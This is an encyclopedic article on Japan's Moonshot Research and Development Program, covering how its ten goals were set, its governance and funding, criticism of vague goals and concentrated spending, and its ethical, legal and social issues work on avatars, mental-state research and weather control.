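# Japan's Moonshot Research Program: Ethics Work, Evaluations and Criticism

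## How the program was set up, 2018 to 2020

The Moonshot Research and Development Program is a Japanese government program that funds research toward ten long-term goals, nine with a target date of 2050 and one with a target date of 2040. The goals include robots that act alongside people, a fault-tolerant quantum computer and the control of extreme weather. The government decided on the program in December 2018, then adopted the first goals and began funding research in 2020. Four public agencies hold the funds and distribute them, mostly to universities and national institutes. The name comes from the Apollo program, the American effort in the 1960s to put people on the moon.

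### Why the government replaced ImPACT

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) set up the Moonshot program. The prime minister chairs the council, which sits in the Cabinet Office and steers national science policy. CSTI had already tried funding risky research through ImPACT, a five-year scheme that the government created in 2013 and modelled on DARPA, the US defense agency that funds high-risk technology. ImPACT recruited researchers with ambitious ideas as program managers and let them run the research across institutions and disciplines.

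In *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), the founding document of December 20, 2018, CSTI credited ImPACT's managers with some significant results in a very short time. But it found that some of the work was not daring or original enough to promise the disruption ImPACT was meant to produce. It also found that few foreign researchers took part and that there was too little international collaboration. The council noted that the United States, the European Union and China were putting far more money into research of this kind.

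A year later, CSTI acknowledged more frankly in *The Management of the Moonshot and new Policy-making in STI* (2019) that the stress on innovation had sometimes turned ImPACT projects into little more than a bridge to companies' own development work. FIRST, which ran from 2010 to 2013, had roughly the opposite problem. Its researchers had a great deal of freedom and produced creative ideas, but people doubted how well those ideas led to radical innovation.

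Kazuhito Hashimoto, a CSTI member who headed the National Institute for Materials Science, proposed the new scheme at a council meeting in June 2018. CSTI approved it on December 20, and the cabinet put 100 billion yen for it into a supplementary budget the next day. The news report *予算 1000億円投入 ムーンショット型研究開発制度発足* (2019) described the way it worked as similar to ImPACT, which was true of individual projects. The larger change was that the government would now set the goals first and then look for people to achieve them, whereas under ImPACT the ideas had come from the applicants.

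CSTI also wanted a way to spend public money on research that would often fail. Its management paper drew on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds can be measured, and uncertainty, where they can't. It argued that companies will take on risk but rarely uncertainty, so the state should fund uncertain research. But Japanese auditing rules push officials toward projects that look certain to succeed. CSTI therefore treated all the projects under one goal as a single portfolio and judged them together, so that one great success could make up for many failures.

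Spreading funding across many projects is a sensible way to protect a bold one from an auditor, but the argument for it is weaker. The approach works reliably when the funder has some idea of each project's chance of success, and CSTI had just defined the program as covering research where nobody has that knowledge.

### How 1,800 suggestions became ten goals

The government set up a panel of outside advisers, the Visionary Council, to propose the program's aims. It first met on March 29, 2019. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係るビジョナリー会議（第１回）* (2019), list six members at that meeting. They included the media artist Yoichi Ochiai, the science-fiction writer Taiyo Fujii, the head of Sony's computer science laboratory, Hiroaki Kitano, and the chairman of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings, Yoshimitsu Kobayashi. CSTI later called the panel "expert scholars", though some members worked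 outside academia.

Kobayashi chaired it. At a conference that December, he explained the reasons for the program by saying that Japan's basic research was "wonderful" but "neither quickly applied nor capable of solving our fundamental problems" (Science|Business, *Researchers invited to submit visions for AI robots...*).

*Areas and Visions for Setting Moonshot Goals* (Kitano, 2019) reports that the general public sent in about 1,800 proposals. A team of 26 officials from the Cabinet Office and eight ministries, described in the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット目標の策定に向けた検討素材の作成について*, used these and the panel's discussions to draft material for possible goals. The panel wanted goals that were inspiring, imaginative and credible, by which it meant scientifically feasible.

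It ended up with 13 visions of the future and 25 example goals in three areas: the aging society, the environment and the frontiers of science. The Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度が目指すもの* lists some very bold ideas, including cyborg technology, avatars for everyone and a thousandfold cut in energy consumption.

The government showed the proposals to researchers from Japan and abroad at a symposium in Tokyo on December 17, 2019. In January 2020 CSTI adopted six goals. On July 14, 2020, the government's Headquarters for Healthcare Policy adopted a seventh, on health. CSTI added two more in 2021 and a tenth, on fusion energy, in 2023. The table shortens the English wording in JST's *Moonshot R&D Program Overview* (2025).

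| Goal | Aim | Target year | Funding agency | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A society in which people are free from limitations of body, brain, space and time | 2050 | JST | 2020 |
| 2 | Ultra-early disease prediction and intervention | 2050 | JST | 2020 |
| 3 | AI robots that learn and adapt on their own and act alongside human beings | 2050 | JST | 2020 |
| 4 | Sustainable resource circulation to recover the global environment | 2050 | NEDO | 2020 |
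| 5 | Sustainable global food supply from unused biological resources | 2050 | BRAIN | 2020 |
| 6 | A fault-tolerant universal quantum computer | 2050 | JST | 2020 |
| 7 | Sustainable care systems that overcome major diseases, for a life without health worries to age 100 | 2040 | AMED | 2020 |
| 8 | Safety from extreme winds and rains, by controlling and modifying the weather | 2050 | JST | 2021 |
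| 9 | A mentally healthy and dynamic society, with more peace of mind and vitality | 2050 | JST | 2021 |
| 10 | A society free from resource constraints, through many uses of fusion energy | 2050 | JST | 2023 |

Four agencies run the program's ten goals. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) runs seven. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) runs the environmental goal, the Bio-oriented Technology Research Advancement Institution (BRAIN) runs the food goal, and the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED) runs Goal 7. There were still ten goals in early December 2026. Scientists objected to the wording of several goals, and to funding research this way at all.

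### Who decides what

CSTI sets the goals, apart from Goal 7. Each goal has narrower targets with their own dates. The responsible ministries then write a "research and development concept" for the goal, which defines the fields the agency should fund. The agency appoints a program director to oversee all work under the goal and recruits project managers through an open call.

The director drafts the portfolio, meaning the choice of projects and the division of money among them, and the agency makes the final decision. Under the 2020 operating guidelines, directors should combine risky projects that have large potential benefits with safer projects that have smaller ones. An idea that needs technical checking can start as a small feasibility study. Directors can move money toward projects that are going well and stop those that seem unlikely to produce results. They serve five-year terms,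 which the agency can renew, and they cannot take part in the research themselves. This last rule, which appears in the Japanese text of the guidelines attached to CSTI's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の基本的考え方について* (2018), keeps directors from funding their own laboratories.

Below that, project managers design the project, pick the participating institutions and divide the budget. They can also speed up, slow down or redirect individual pieces of research. They may keep their other jobs.

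The Strategy Promotion Council, a panel of researchers, people from industry and ministry officials, sits above the agencies. It hears a progress report from each agency every year, advises on the portfolios and approves the general approach to them. Under the evaluation rules, CSTI decides in a goal's fifth year whether the research continues (the healthcare headquarters decides for Goal 7), and support can last at most ten years.

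At a meeting on January 30, 2020, Hashimoto pointed out that ten years of work starting in 2020 would end in 2030, 20 years before 2050 (CSTI, *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議有識者議員懇談会 議事概要*, 2020). He wanted applicants to explain how their work would continue after 2030, whether as another national project or with industry, and if so which industry. He said that in his experience the link to the next stage fails unless people can see it several years ahead. The official in charge promised only to ask the ministries and agencies whether the call for applications could include the point.

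The first call opened in February 2020. Researchers based abroad could apply, a change meant to fix one of ImPACT's faults, but Science|Business found that the application instructions were then available only in Japanese.

### Goal 1, from the wording to a project

Goal 1 is to free people from the limitations of body, brain, space and time. Its targets narrow this vague aim to "cybernetic avatars", the program's term for robots, on-screen figures and devices, some of them inside the body, that extend what a person can do. One target for 2030 is for one person to be able to operate ten or more avatars on a single task as fast and as precisely as a single avatar.

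The education ministry gave a social reason for the work in its concept paper: Japan's workforce is shrinking, and older people or people caring for relatives could do more if they did not have to be physically present or physically strong. JST appointed Norihiro Hagita, a professor at Osaka University of Arts, as program director. By April 2025 he oversaw seven project managers.

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at the University of Osaka, leads a project to develop avatars that a person can control remotely, several at a time. The avatars are meant to convey the operator's intentions and reactions well enough for a warm conversation. JST expects people to use them in jobs, schools, medical care and daily life. Under the same goal, Yoko Yamanishi of Kyushu University is working on avatars that would patrol the inside of human cells and remove diseased ones. The two projects are hard to see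 as one research program, but the goal is loose enough to include both.

### The money

Japanese ministries normally budget year by year, but the Moonshot agencies keep standing funds from which they can pay for research over many years. According to a Cabinet Office outline, 80 billion of the first 100 billion yen (about 830 million euros in early 2020) went through the education ministry to JST, and 20 billion went through the economy ministry to NEDO. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2019 brought in the other two agencies, with 10 billion yen for AMED and 5 billion for BRAIN.

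Takahiro Ueyama, who chaired the January 2020 meeting, closed it by asking whether 100 billion yen would be enough. The government added another 80 billion yen in the fiscal 2021 supplementary budget, most of it for JST. MEXT's *令和5年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023), the education ministry's review sheet for the program, records 152.2 billion yen for JST in the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget, the largest single payment so far and about one and a half times the program's initial funding.

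No single budget document among those cited here gives a total for all four agencies, so the total has to come from adding up their separate figures:

- JST had received 158.7 billion yen by April 28, 2023, according to JST's *革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱第５条に基づく公表事項* (2023). The supplement later that year brings this to 310.9 billion.
- NEDO's fund stood at 50.4 billion yen on June 16, 2025, in NEDO's *産業技術・環境・産業標準政策推進研究開発等事業費補助金（ムーンショット型研究開発基金補助金） 交付要綱及び実施要領に基づく公表* (2025).
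- BRAIN had received about 8.3 billion yen by fiscal 2022, going by the agriculture ministry's budget sheets, the later of which is MAFF's *ムーンショット型農林水産研究開発事業*.
- AMED still held 54.5 billion yen at the end of March 2026, in AMED's *多年度にわたる基金事業のＰＤＣＡ強化*, so it must have taken in more than that.

These sums total roughly 420 billion yen as of March 2026, a little over four times the opening sum. The AMED figure is the least certain, because the same budget line also covers medical research that companies help pay for. The total also leaves out some of the smaller yearly top-ups, which came to about 2.8 billion yen across the four agencies in fiscal 2025, according to Ministry of Finance figures.

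Much of this money goes unspent for a long time. JST paid out 23.8 billion yen in fiscal 2022 and had 114.8 billion left at the end of that year. By contrast, BRAIN's parent organization, NARO, reported in *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2021に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高等の公表* (2026) that BRAIN had only 2.8 billion yen left at the end of fiscal 2025, after spending 1.1 billion in the final quarter.

### Where ethics came in

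ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that research raises, and the term also covers the work of anticipating and handling them. It comes from the US Human Genome Project, which from 1990 set aside part of its budget to study how knowledge of people's genes would affect matters such as privacy and discrimination.

The Moonshot program included ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) from the start. In the founding document, CSTI promised a structure for researchers from many fields, including the humanities and social sciences, to help respond to these issues. The stated purpose was to help research results pass smoothly into use. The operating guidelines listed ELSI alongside mathematical science as support that cuts across projects. Agencies had to bring directors together with specialists and create a way for project managers to get the specialists' help. But a manager would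 receive that help only if the director thought it necessary and the manager wanted it.

Under that rule alone, a manager who saw no ethical problem in a project could skip ELSI work. The education ministry went somewhat further in its concept papers for Goals 1 to 3 by calling for ELSI work as part of the research, but it let JST and the directors decide what form the work would take.

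## Objections to the goals and to the concentration of money, from 2019

Criticism of the Moonshot program began before its goals were set, and some of the earliest complaints came from inside the Visionary Council. Some critics thought the proposed aims were vague or treated them as science fiction. Others asked why 100 billion yen should go to a small number of projects while universities struggled to pay for ordinary research.

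### The draft aims and the press

The panel presented its 25 example goals on July 31, 2019. Nikkei's *Tokyo readies $1bn for cyborg and waste elimination research* had reported them two days earlier, with deadlines from 2035 to 2060. The goals included cyborg technology to replace failing bodily functions, artificial hibernation for humans, and AI robots that would make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all by 2050. Global Government Forum's *Japan sets out its goals in $1bn technological research programme* (2019) also listed the full automation of farming, forestry and fishing by 2040.

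Nikkei covered all this soberly, as industrial policy, while foreign outlets treated it more humorously. Futurism's *Japan Pledges $900 Million to Cyborg, Human Hibernation Research* appeared under the label "Mr. Roboto". In May 2020, after the government had adopted Goal 1, SoraNews24's *Japanese government proposes cyborgs and robotic avatars for all by 2050* (2020) called the plan "a great relief" from that spring's bad news and suggested that an official diagram might involve the armor of Vegeta, a character in the manga *Dragon Ball*. Neither article argued that the aims were wrong or that the money was wasted.

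Calling the goals science fiction was a weak criticism, because the panel had wanted some science fiction in them. According to CSTI's minutes of the July meeting, Kitano told his colleagues that the space aims were basically the Japanese science-fiction series *Gundam* and that the avatars belonged to the world of another, *Ghost in the Shell*. The panel privately called its frontier-science area "turning wild fantasies into reality".

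The more serious complaint was that the goals were vague. On May 23, 2019, officials showed the panel 21 draft aims. Taiyo Fujii, the panel's science-fiction writer, had read them all and said that most did not make clear what anyone was going to do, according to CSTI's minutes of the meeting. They relied on words such as "lead", "pursue" and "innovate", which describe movement without a destination, and he thought a moonshot needed one.

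Panel members disagreed about how exact a goal should be. Naohiro Nishiguchi, who ran an innovation network, wanted goals that anyone could check, and proposed completing rescues within 15 minutes of a natural disaster anywhere in the world. The artist Hiromi Marisa Ozaki, known as Sputniko!, worried that goals could be too strict. Shinya Yamanaka had done his prizewinning stem-cell work with money from a program on immune disease, which his project did not really fit, and a stricter goal might have excluded him. Kobayashi, the chair, concluded that the officials' drafts and the panel's ambitions differed somewhat, and the panel wrote its own list.

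### Goal 1 against Kitano's criteria

Kitano had told the panel in his slides, *Moonshot Projectの本質は何か？*, that a moonshot's success depends on the choice of goal. He wrote that the goal should fit in one sentence, be clear to anyone and have an impact. It should also allow for milestones, with the first results reaching the market within three to five years.

One of his models was RoboCup, the robot football competition he helped found. Its goal is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the World Cup champions under FIFA rules by 2050. Long before that date, it led to a company that used football-robot technology in warehouses, which Amazon bought for more than 80 billion yen.

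In a second set of slides, *２１世紀型ムーンショットのあり方*, Kitano added that a goal should be a commitment and not a slogan. He also did not want engineers to build a technology and then hope somebody would use it, or a moonshot to gradually become just one more priority research field.

Goal 1 promises, by 2050, a society in which people are "free from limitations of body, brain, space, and time". The goal is short, and achieving it would certainly have an impact. But it is much less clear than a goal such as winning a football match, because nobody could say at the end of 2050 whether it had been achieved.

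The sentence also contains no milestones, so they have to come from the targets beneath it. The 2030 target of one person running ten or more avatars is a good milestone, because a laboratory can test it. The others in the education ministry's draft plan, *「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」研究開発構想（案）* (2020), are looser. By 2050, anyone who wishes should be able to expand their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities to the "top level", but the target does not specify whose top level. By 2030, researchers should "propose" a new way of living that takes social norms into account, which a committee could do with little work.

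By Kitano's own standard, Goal 1 is mostly a slogan, though it has one good milestone. That does not condemn the whole program. Goal 6, for example, is to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which can be judged by whether the machine exists. The government also rewrote some of the program's targets in 2025.

Hideaki Shiroyama, a public-policy scholar at the University of Tokyo, later took up the same problem and mentioned Moonshot by name. Shiroyama (2024) argued in *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築* that programs of this type need missions whose achievement can be measured but which the government can still revise. He also wanted the missions to be chosen more openly. The European Union had involved citizens in setting its research missions, while Japan ran its programs from the top down.

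The public sent in ideas for Moonshot, but an official told the panel in July 2019 that these served only as illustrations and that the government would not adopt them directly.

Defenders of hard or vague goals usually argue that missing them can still be worthwhile. According to Global Government Forum, experts quoted in *Nature* thought a project that falls short might count as a success if, for instance, it creates a new community of researchers around a problem. Anousheh Ansari, head of the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, said that her prizes had done this for private spaceflight, according to Science|Business' *Japan looks to research moonshots to solve long-term structural problems* (2020).

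This is a fair defense of an ambitious goal but a poor defense of a vague one. The X Prize set a specific task, so everyone could see whether a team had completed it, and the new community was a bonus. If the goal is unclear and a new community also counts as success, it is hard to tell what would count as failure.

### "Selection and concentration"

Japanese critics of research policy often use the phrase "selection and concentration" (選択と集中) to describe the government picking priority fields or projects and directing money to them, instead of spreading it across whatever researchers want to study. More general funding comes mainly from block grants, which national universities receive each year for salaries and running costs, and from kakenhi, competitive grants for research on topics that scientists choose themselves.

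Most of the criticism is about this policy as a whole. In the review *Japanese Science Policies and Their Impacts on Scientific Research* (2025), Akira Muto blames the weakening of Japanese research on the combination of "selection and concentration", competition for grants, and shrinking block grants. Muto first wrote that these policies "have undermined" the country's long-term research, but changed this to "appear to have undermined" in a version posted twelve days later. The change is sensible because it is hard to separate the effect of one policy from everything else that happened to Japanese universities over the same years.

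Ryo Hirasawa of the Institute for Future Engineering criticizes large science projects in general, such as those costing 3 billion yen or more. In *STI政策に関する「我が国の基本的課題のレビュー」(13)*, Hirasawa (2025) wrote that politicians decide on them without proper deliberation and that their management is lax.

At the May 2019 meeting, Yoichi Ochiai reported that critics on Twitter were saying Moonshot's 100 billion yen could have gone into block grants. Fujii said that some scientists in basic research felt the money had been taken from their funding. Ochiai thought a single chart showing how much went to each agency, to the universities and to Moonshot would answer much of this criticism, especially if companies matched the public money.

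Kitano also said that day that he did not think the same management could handle both concentrated investment in a fixed goal and free, exploratory research that could fail. CSTI's founding document called for both. Hiroto Izumi, an aide to the prime minister, answered that doing both would spread limited money too thin, and asked the panel to concentrate on investment in a fixed goal.

### Kitano's case for open-ended research

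Kitano returned to the question in July and predicted that many moonshot projects would stall before reaching their goals. In his spoken remarks he said this would happen at 70 to 80 percent of the goal, but the slide he submitted, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係るビジョナリー会議(第4回)委員提出資料* (2019), put the range at 50 to 80 percent. He expected that the breakthrough needed to restart a project would often come from unrelated research.

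He compared Moonshot with Apollo, which had one goal and about ten years, and which he saw as mainly an engineering challenge. Japan's program had several goals, 20 or 30 years away, which depended more on new science and often on changes in society. The final step toward a goal might require a new material, a result in behavioral psychology or a piece of design, and nobody could know in advance which one to fund. So he asked that research with no set goal receive at least as much money as Moonshot, from taxes, donations and industry.

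He had given examples in May. The gene-editing tool CRISPR came from research on microbes' immune systems, and the researchers behind deep learning kept working on it through years when AI was out of fashion. These examples are good evidence that important discoveries come from research nobody made a priority. They don't show that moonshots stall at any particular percentage, and Kitano offered no count of past projects to support his figure. It is also unclear what 50 percent would mean for a goal like Goal 1.

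Still, the demand for equal funding can be defended without the number, using only the weaker claim that some of the missing pieces will come from areas the planners did not consider. That claim is hard to dispute for a program with a 30-year horizon.

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, had made a similar proposal for government research spending as a whole on April 16, 2019. It wanted to replace "selection and concentration" with "strategy and emergence". "Strategy" meant research on national problems, and "emergence" meant varied research without a set task or a short-term goal. Under the proposal, the government could keep its large directed programs but would also fund "emergence" research properly.

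Takuya Hirai, then the minister for science and technology policy, agreed with Kitano at the same July meeting. He said Moonshot would keep its 100 billion yen and that he wanted officials to prepare about the same amount separately for emergent research.

### What emergent research received

The result was the Program to Support Emergent Research, which would give scientists, mainly in their late 30s to mid-40s, up to ten years of funding for work with no government target. JST's *Japan Launches Two Globally Watched R&D Projects in Quest of True Innovation* (2020) reports that the program first received 55 billion yen, in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2019. Moonshot got 15 billion in that budget, on top of 102 billion in the two before it. Emergent research therefore started with a little under half as much money as Moonshot had received, which was a real concession but well short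 of what Hirai had promised.

JST wrote that each researcher would receive 15 to 30 million yen a year, which is hard to reconcile with the budget of 55 billion yen. Divided among 700 researchers, the low end of the planned number, that budget comes to just under 8 million yen a year each over ten years. Seikaren, a federation of Japanese life-science societies, later put the grants at 7 million yen a year, which is much closer to that amount.

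Kazuhito Hashimoto, who had first proposed Moonshot, answered critics of science policy at a symposium in Tokyo on December 26, 2019. He said he welcomed criticism, but Japan had to act on any solution that looked good. He added that the science budget would not rise sharply just because people pressed the government to spend more. On that view, scientists who wanted Moonshot's 100 billion yen to go to block grants were assuming that the finance ministry would have provided it for that purpose, which is far from certain.

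The program's defenders also deny that it depends on a few winners. An interviewee who explained CSTI's approach to the International Science Council said that the portfolio spreads the risk.

Astro Teller, who runs moonshots at Google's parent company, advised the government in December 2019 to start with 100 teams, cut them to 30 or 40 by the second year and to 20 in the third. Goal 1 had seven project managers in April 2025. Each can bring in several institutions, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but this is still a much narrower portfolio than Teller advised.

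### How the sums compare

The comparison below uses the roughly 420 billion yen that the four Moonshot agencies had received by March 2026. The figures for kakenhi and block grants come from slides that Seikaren adapted from a March 2024 symposium, *日本の研究力の低下と基盤的研究費について*.

| Funding | Yen per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, money paid into the funds | about 52 billion | average, fiscal 2018 to 2025 |
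| Moonshot, money JST paid out | 23.8 billion | fiscal 2022 |
| Kakenhi | 237.7 billion | fiscal 2023 |
| Block grants to national universities | 1,078.4 billion | fiscal 2023 |

Moonshot's average income is therefore a little over a fifth of kakenhi and about a twentieth of the block grants. But its income has sometimes jumped far above that average. The 152.2 billion yen that JST received in the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget was nearly two-thirds of that year's kakenhi.

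Block grants to universities fell from 1,241.5 billion yen in 2004 to 1,097.1 billion in 2018, before Moonshot had spent anything. That drop was almost nine-tenths of the total fall from 2004 to 2023, so the timing doesn't support the charge that Moonshot took the universities' money. Much of the rest came in 2020, when the government moved support for tuition waivers into a separate budget.

The critics make a stronger case when they ask what else the money could have funded. An extra 52 billion yen a year would have reversed about a third of the cut since 2004. But most of Moonshot's money came from one-off supplementary budgets, which a university can't safely use to hire permanent staff.

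Seikaren's main complaint was about kakenhi. Total funding grew by 17 percent between fiscal 2006 and 2017, but the number of awards grew by 60 percent, so the average award shrank. After accounting for inflation and the weak yen, it had lost half its value in ten years. A scientist with a grant in the smallest standard class gets less than 1.3 million yen a year.

The slides also include evidence that these small grants are good value. Among researchers at national universities with 5 to 10 million yen in competitive funding, those who got at least half of it from kakenhi had four to six citations per 10 million yen, compared with one or two for those who relied mainly on other competitive grants.

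The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about Moonshot, which Seikaren did not mention. The comparison includes no one with a budget on Moonshot's scale. The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to who funds them, and a project meant to produce a working robot may be doing well without many citations.

Seikaren attributed the gap to how agencies such as JST set strategic goals. It said they study which fields are already active around the world, so the research starts late. This criticism applies less well to Moonshot, whose planners started from an imagined future and worked backward. Seikaren asked the government to roughly double kakenhi, to 480 billion yen.

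### The dispute in 2026

Politicians have since pushed for more kakenhi funding. The Japan Innovation Party (Nippon Ishin no Kai) had a large increase written into its coalition agreement of October 2025. In *科学技術創造立国復活のための投資に向けた提言* (June 2026), the party reported that the fiscal 2026 budget had raised kakenhi by more than 10 billion yen, the first rise of that size in 15 years. It wants to double kakenhi eventually.

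Keidanren called in May 2026 for an early doubling of kakenhi and for larger block grants. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi answered that the government was seriously considering bold spending. Her example was better shared equipment, which she said would "in effect" double research money. That could help laboratories a good deal, but it would not double the grants themselves.

None of these demands mentions Moonshot, and the government still chooses priorities. In its science plan for 2026 to 2030, it promises more money for basic research along with a "strategic focus" on selected technologies. A change in budgeting may threaten Moonshot more directly. Takaichi said in April 2026 that she would end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets and pay for continuing programs from the regular budget, where Moonshot would have to compete with kakenhi and the block grants every year.

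## Work on ethical, legal and social issues, 2019 to 2026

At the Tokyo symposium in December 2019, a working group on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) concluded that Japan had many ELSI activities but that most were "not well organized nor institutionalized", according to JST's *Summary of the WG session*. The group called ELSI work a key to the success of such a disruptive program.

The group wanted ELSI work at every stage, from the call for proposals to the evaluation of results. It also asked for researcher training, a discussion forum for each goal, and money for all of this. Its chair, the mathematician Motoko Kotani, closed by proposing teams that would support the whole program across its goals. The proposal appears in the Cabinet Office's *Wrap Up Presentations on the Moonshot Goals by the Chairs of the WGs*.

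### Three ways to organize the work

One speaker, Atsuo Kishimoto of Osaka University, thought Japan could benefit from coming late, since the United States had 30 years of experience to learn from. Kishimoto, in *Emerging technologies and the policy vacuum*, described three models that had emerged at Genome Canada, a funder that made ELSI research compulsory in its large science projects:

- **Stand-alone:** the funder pays for ELSI research directly, as a project of its own.
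- **Embedded:** a larger science project pays for the ELSI research, but the two have no real connection.
- **Integrated:** ELSI researchers and scientists work together. Kishimoto called this the most rewarding model, but a challenging one.

An outsider can't always tell embedded work from integrated work, because both are done within a science project. A workable test is whether the ELSI researchers have a way to change what the engineers do.

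Kishimoto also said he expected critics to ask whether researchers paid by a program were free to criticize it, whether their work had any noticeable effect, and how anyone would measure that effect.

### What the rules require

Moonshot's operating guidelines leave help with ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) optional. By contrast, the US Congress required the Human Genome Project to spend at least 5 percent of its outside research budget on ELSI. JST wrote an ELSI primer for natural scientists, including those in the program, with short entries they could read during breaks from research.

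Kotani's program-wide teams do not appear in CSTI's records of 2025 and 2026. In those records, each goal has its own ELSI arrangements. The Strategy Promotion Council comes closest to overseeing these arrangements, because every goal reports to it. But according to CSTI's minutes for March 2026, most goals had about 15 minutes to report on everything, including research results, startups and staff.

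### Goal 1: a certification mark for avatars

Norihiro Hagita, the director of Goal 1, said in a 2021 interview published by CSTI that researchers in law and ethics had taken part from the start. In 2022 he added two projects on social acceptance, reasoning that avatars would not come into use without suitable laws and institutions. Fumio Shimpo, a legal scholar, leads one of them. His project seems to follow the stand-alone model, although he works with Hiroshi Ishiguro's project on remote-controlled avatars.

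Shimpo's main product is a conformity assessment system, a procedure for checking new avatars against a standard. Hagita compared the intended result to the CE mark on electrical goods, which shows that a product meets European rules. Such a system needs one body to certify the avatars and another to accredit the certifier. According to CSTI's minutes, Hagita said in April 2025 that his team was still setting up the arrangements for certification and accreditation, and he did not name either body.

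Shimpo had planned the system for 2030, but the work with Ishiguro brought it forward to 2025. Hagita said it followed ISO, the international standards body, and that he expected it to receive a number as a Japanese national standard within the year. Every avatar in Ishiguro's pavilion at the Osaka Expo already carried the mark. The people behind it were still deciding who should award it, so it is hard to see what it could assure visitors of.

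Mamoru Mitsuishi, a CSTI member, asked what the assessment would cover, since an avatar's use would presumably affect how it should be tested. Hagita did not say, but replied that the EU's AI Act still lacked a working system of this kind and that Japan could set one up first.

At a meeting in March 2026, Hagita reported a finished standard that lets different avatars and AI robots connect to the same system. This is useful to companies but does not show that an avatar is safe. The minutes do not record him mentioning the certification mark.

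Ryota Kanai's project, also under Goal 1, develops brain-machine interfaces, which read brain activity so that a person can control a device by thought. In one version, researchers use a catheter to thread a sensor into a small vein in the brain without opening the skull. In pigs, the sensor still worked after 49 days.

Hagita told CSTI that Kanai was a vice-chair in UNESCO's work on the ethics of these interfaces, which was due to produce a recommendation in 2025. Kanai's role gives the program influence over rules well beyond Japan. He knows the technology far better than most ethicists do, but he also stands to benefit from rules that allow it.

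### What the advisers asked in April 2025

The Strategy Promotion Council had asked whether putting monitoring devices or cells into healthy people could be scientifically or ethically justified. When CSTI took up the question at its April 2025 hearing on Goal 1, Hagita answered that he was not really considering this for ordinary people. His teams were working on devices that people would swallow or stick to their skin, and the sensors in pigs would supply accurate measurements to check those devices against.

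Hagita had also presented a forecast that avatars, including those inside the body, would be worth 5.5 trillion yen in 2030. Later in the hearing, Hiroaki Suga, a chemist on the council, said it seemed contradictory to promise a market for something while saying that it was not for people. Hagita replied that the forecast came from a think tank and would need to change.

Yasuhiro Sato, a banker on the council, supported the research but said the law was not ready for crimes and accidents involving avatars. He also worried that someone might use devices inside the body maliciously, and that avatars would widen the gap between rich and poor if only some people could use them.

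Hagita addressed crime by describing an exercise that had started that year. One team tries to break through an avatar's identity checks, for example to impersonate its operator, while another team defends them. He repeated that the work on devices inside the body had so far involved only pigs. He did not directly answer the question about rich and poor.

Hagita had discussed this issue before. Earlier in the same hearing, he had explained that one of Goal 1's targets mentions social norms because people in 2020 feared a gap in abilities. When a science communicator asked in the 2021 interview whether people who chose not to use avatars would lose out, he said that each person would decide how to use the technology. That is a reasonable answer for people who don't want an avatar, but it doesn't address those who can't afford one.

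The government changed Goal 1's targets in November 2025. The target for brain-machine interfaces is now to help people with disabilities communicate. The target for devices inside the body is now to develop treatments with few side effects. Both are much easier to defend than enhancing healthy people. The minutes do not show whether the ethical objections caused the change.

### Goal 9: guidelines for research on the mind

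Goal 9 funds research into states of mind. Toshikazu Nambu, a businessman on the Strategy Promotion Council, said in March 2026 that such work could be frightening if politics became involved, according to CSTI's minutes. JST's representative, Koga, pointed to the goal's guidelines as protection against misuse.

JST published provisional ELSI guidelines for Moonshot Goal 9 in fiscal 2024 and revised them in fiscal 2025, adding a checklist to show researchers how to apply them. The *Moonshot Goal 9 ELSI Guidelines* (2025) are also meant for research participants and the public, who can send comments. Koga said that the guidelines set out values, principles and courses of action, and that researchers should check their work against them. The values include basic human rights and social fairness.

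In one Goal 9 project, for example, researchers led by Akitoyo Hishimoto found unusual patterns of DNA methylation, chemical tags that affect how genes work, in people affected by abuse or suicide. They hope a blood test could one day identify abused children who are unable to tell anyone.

A researcher who takes human rights seriously would need to ask who may consent to the test when a parent may be the abuser, and who should see the result. Another question, one of fairness, is whether a positive result could later affect the child at school or work. A wrong result could also lead officials to suspect an innocent family.

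The provisional guidelines had no legal force. JST wrote in them that it would not exclude research over possible risks in later use, provided researchers managed those risks. The review committee consisted of the program director, deputy directors, advisers, project managers and JST staff. They understood the research, but some also ran the projects, which is very close to the conflict of interest Kishimoto had warned about.

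There is also pressure not to make the guidelines too strict. Mutsuko Hatano, a CSTI member, feared that limits on the use of personal data would hold back the analysis and expected researchers to ask for looser rules. Koga said JST did not want rules so strict that they stopped research altogether.

### Goal 8: who agrees to a change in the weather

Weather control can harm people who never agreed to it. For example, an attempt to weaken rain over one city might move the rain to another. Takemasa Miyoshi, the goal's director, told CSTI in 2024 that public acceptance was one of three main problems. The others were whether people can control something as chaotic as weather, and whether human effort can match the energy in a storm.

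This goal comes closest to the integrated model. In *気象制御に関わるELSIへの取り組み*, Sasaoka, Hatori and Matsuyama (2023) described a joint ELSI team that met about once a month. The three belonged to different technical projects, and in 2023 their team also began interviewing the projects' technical staff. Among other misunderstandings, they worried that people might think disasters would no longer matter once weather control worked.

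Some of the researchers have questioned the word "control". Yamaguchi (2024) contrasted controlling heavy rain, a one-sided attempt to suppress it, with caring for it, a relationship in which both sides benefit. Researchers at Ehime University propose a "weather commons", in which communities would manage the weather together. However, according to Asia Research News' *Weather commons as collaborative weather management*, the idea's main diagram came from online workshops with 15 experts in fields from engineering to art.

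The program has described the problem of cross-border harm more fully than any solution. In an early roadmap, JST placed agreement between regions and states before any use of weather control. JST's *MS8における気象制御の研究開発に関する責任ある研究・イノベーションのための原則 (暫定案)* (2025), interim principles for responsible research, warns that experiments could change the distribution of water and cause unexpected damage. In its *Call for Comments* on the principles, JST said that weather control would need both domestic and international rules.

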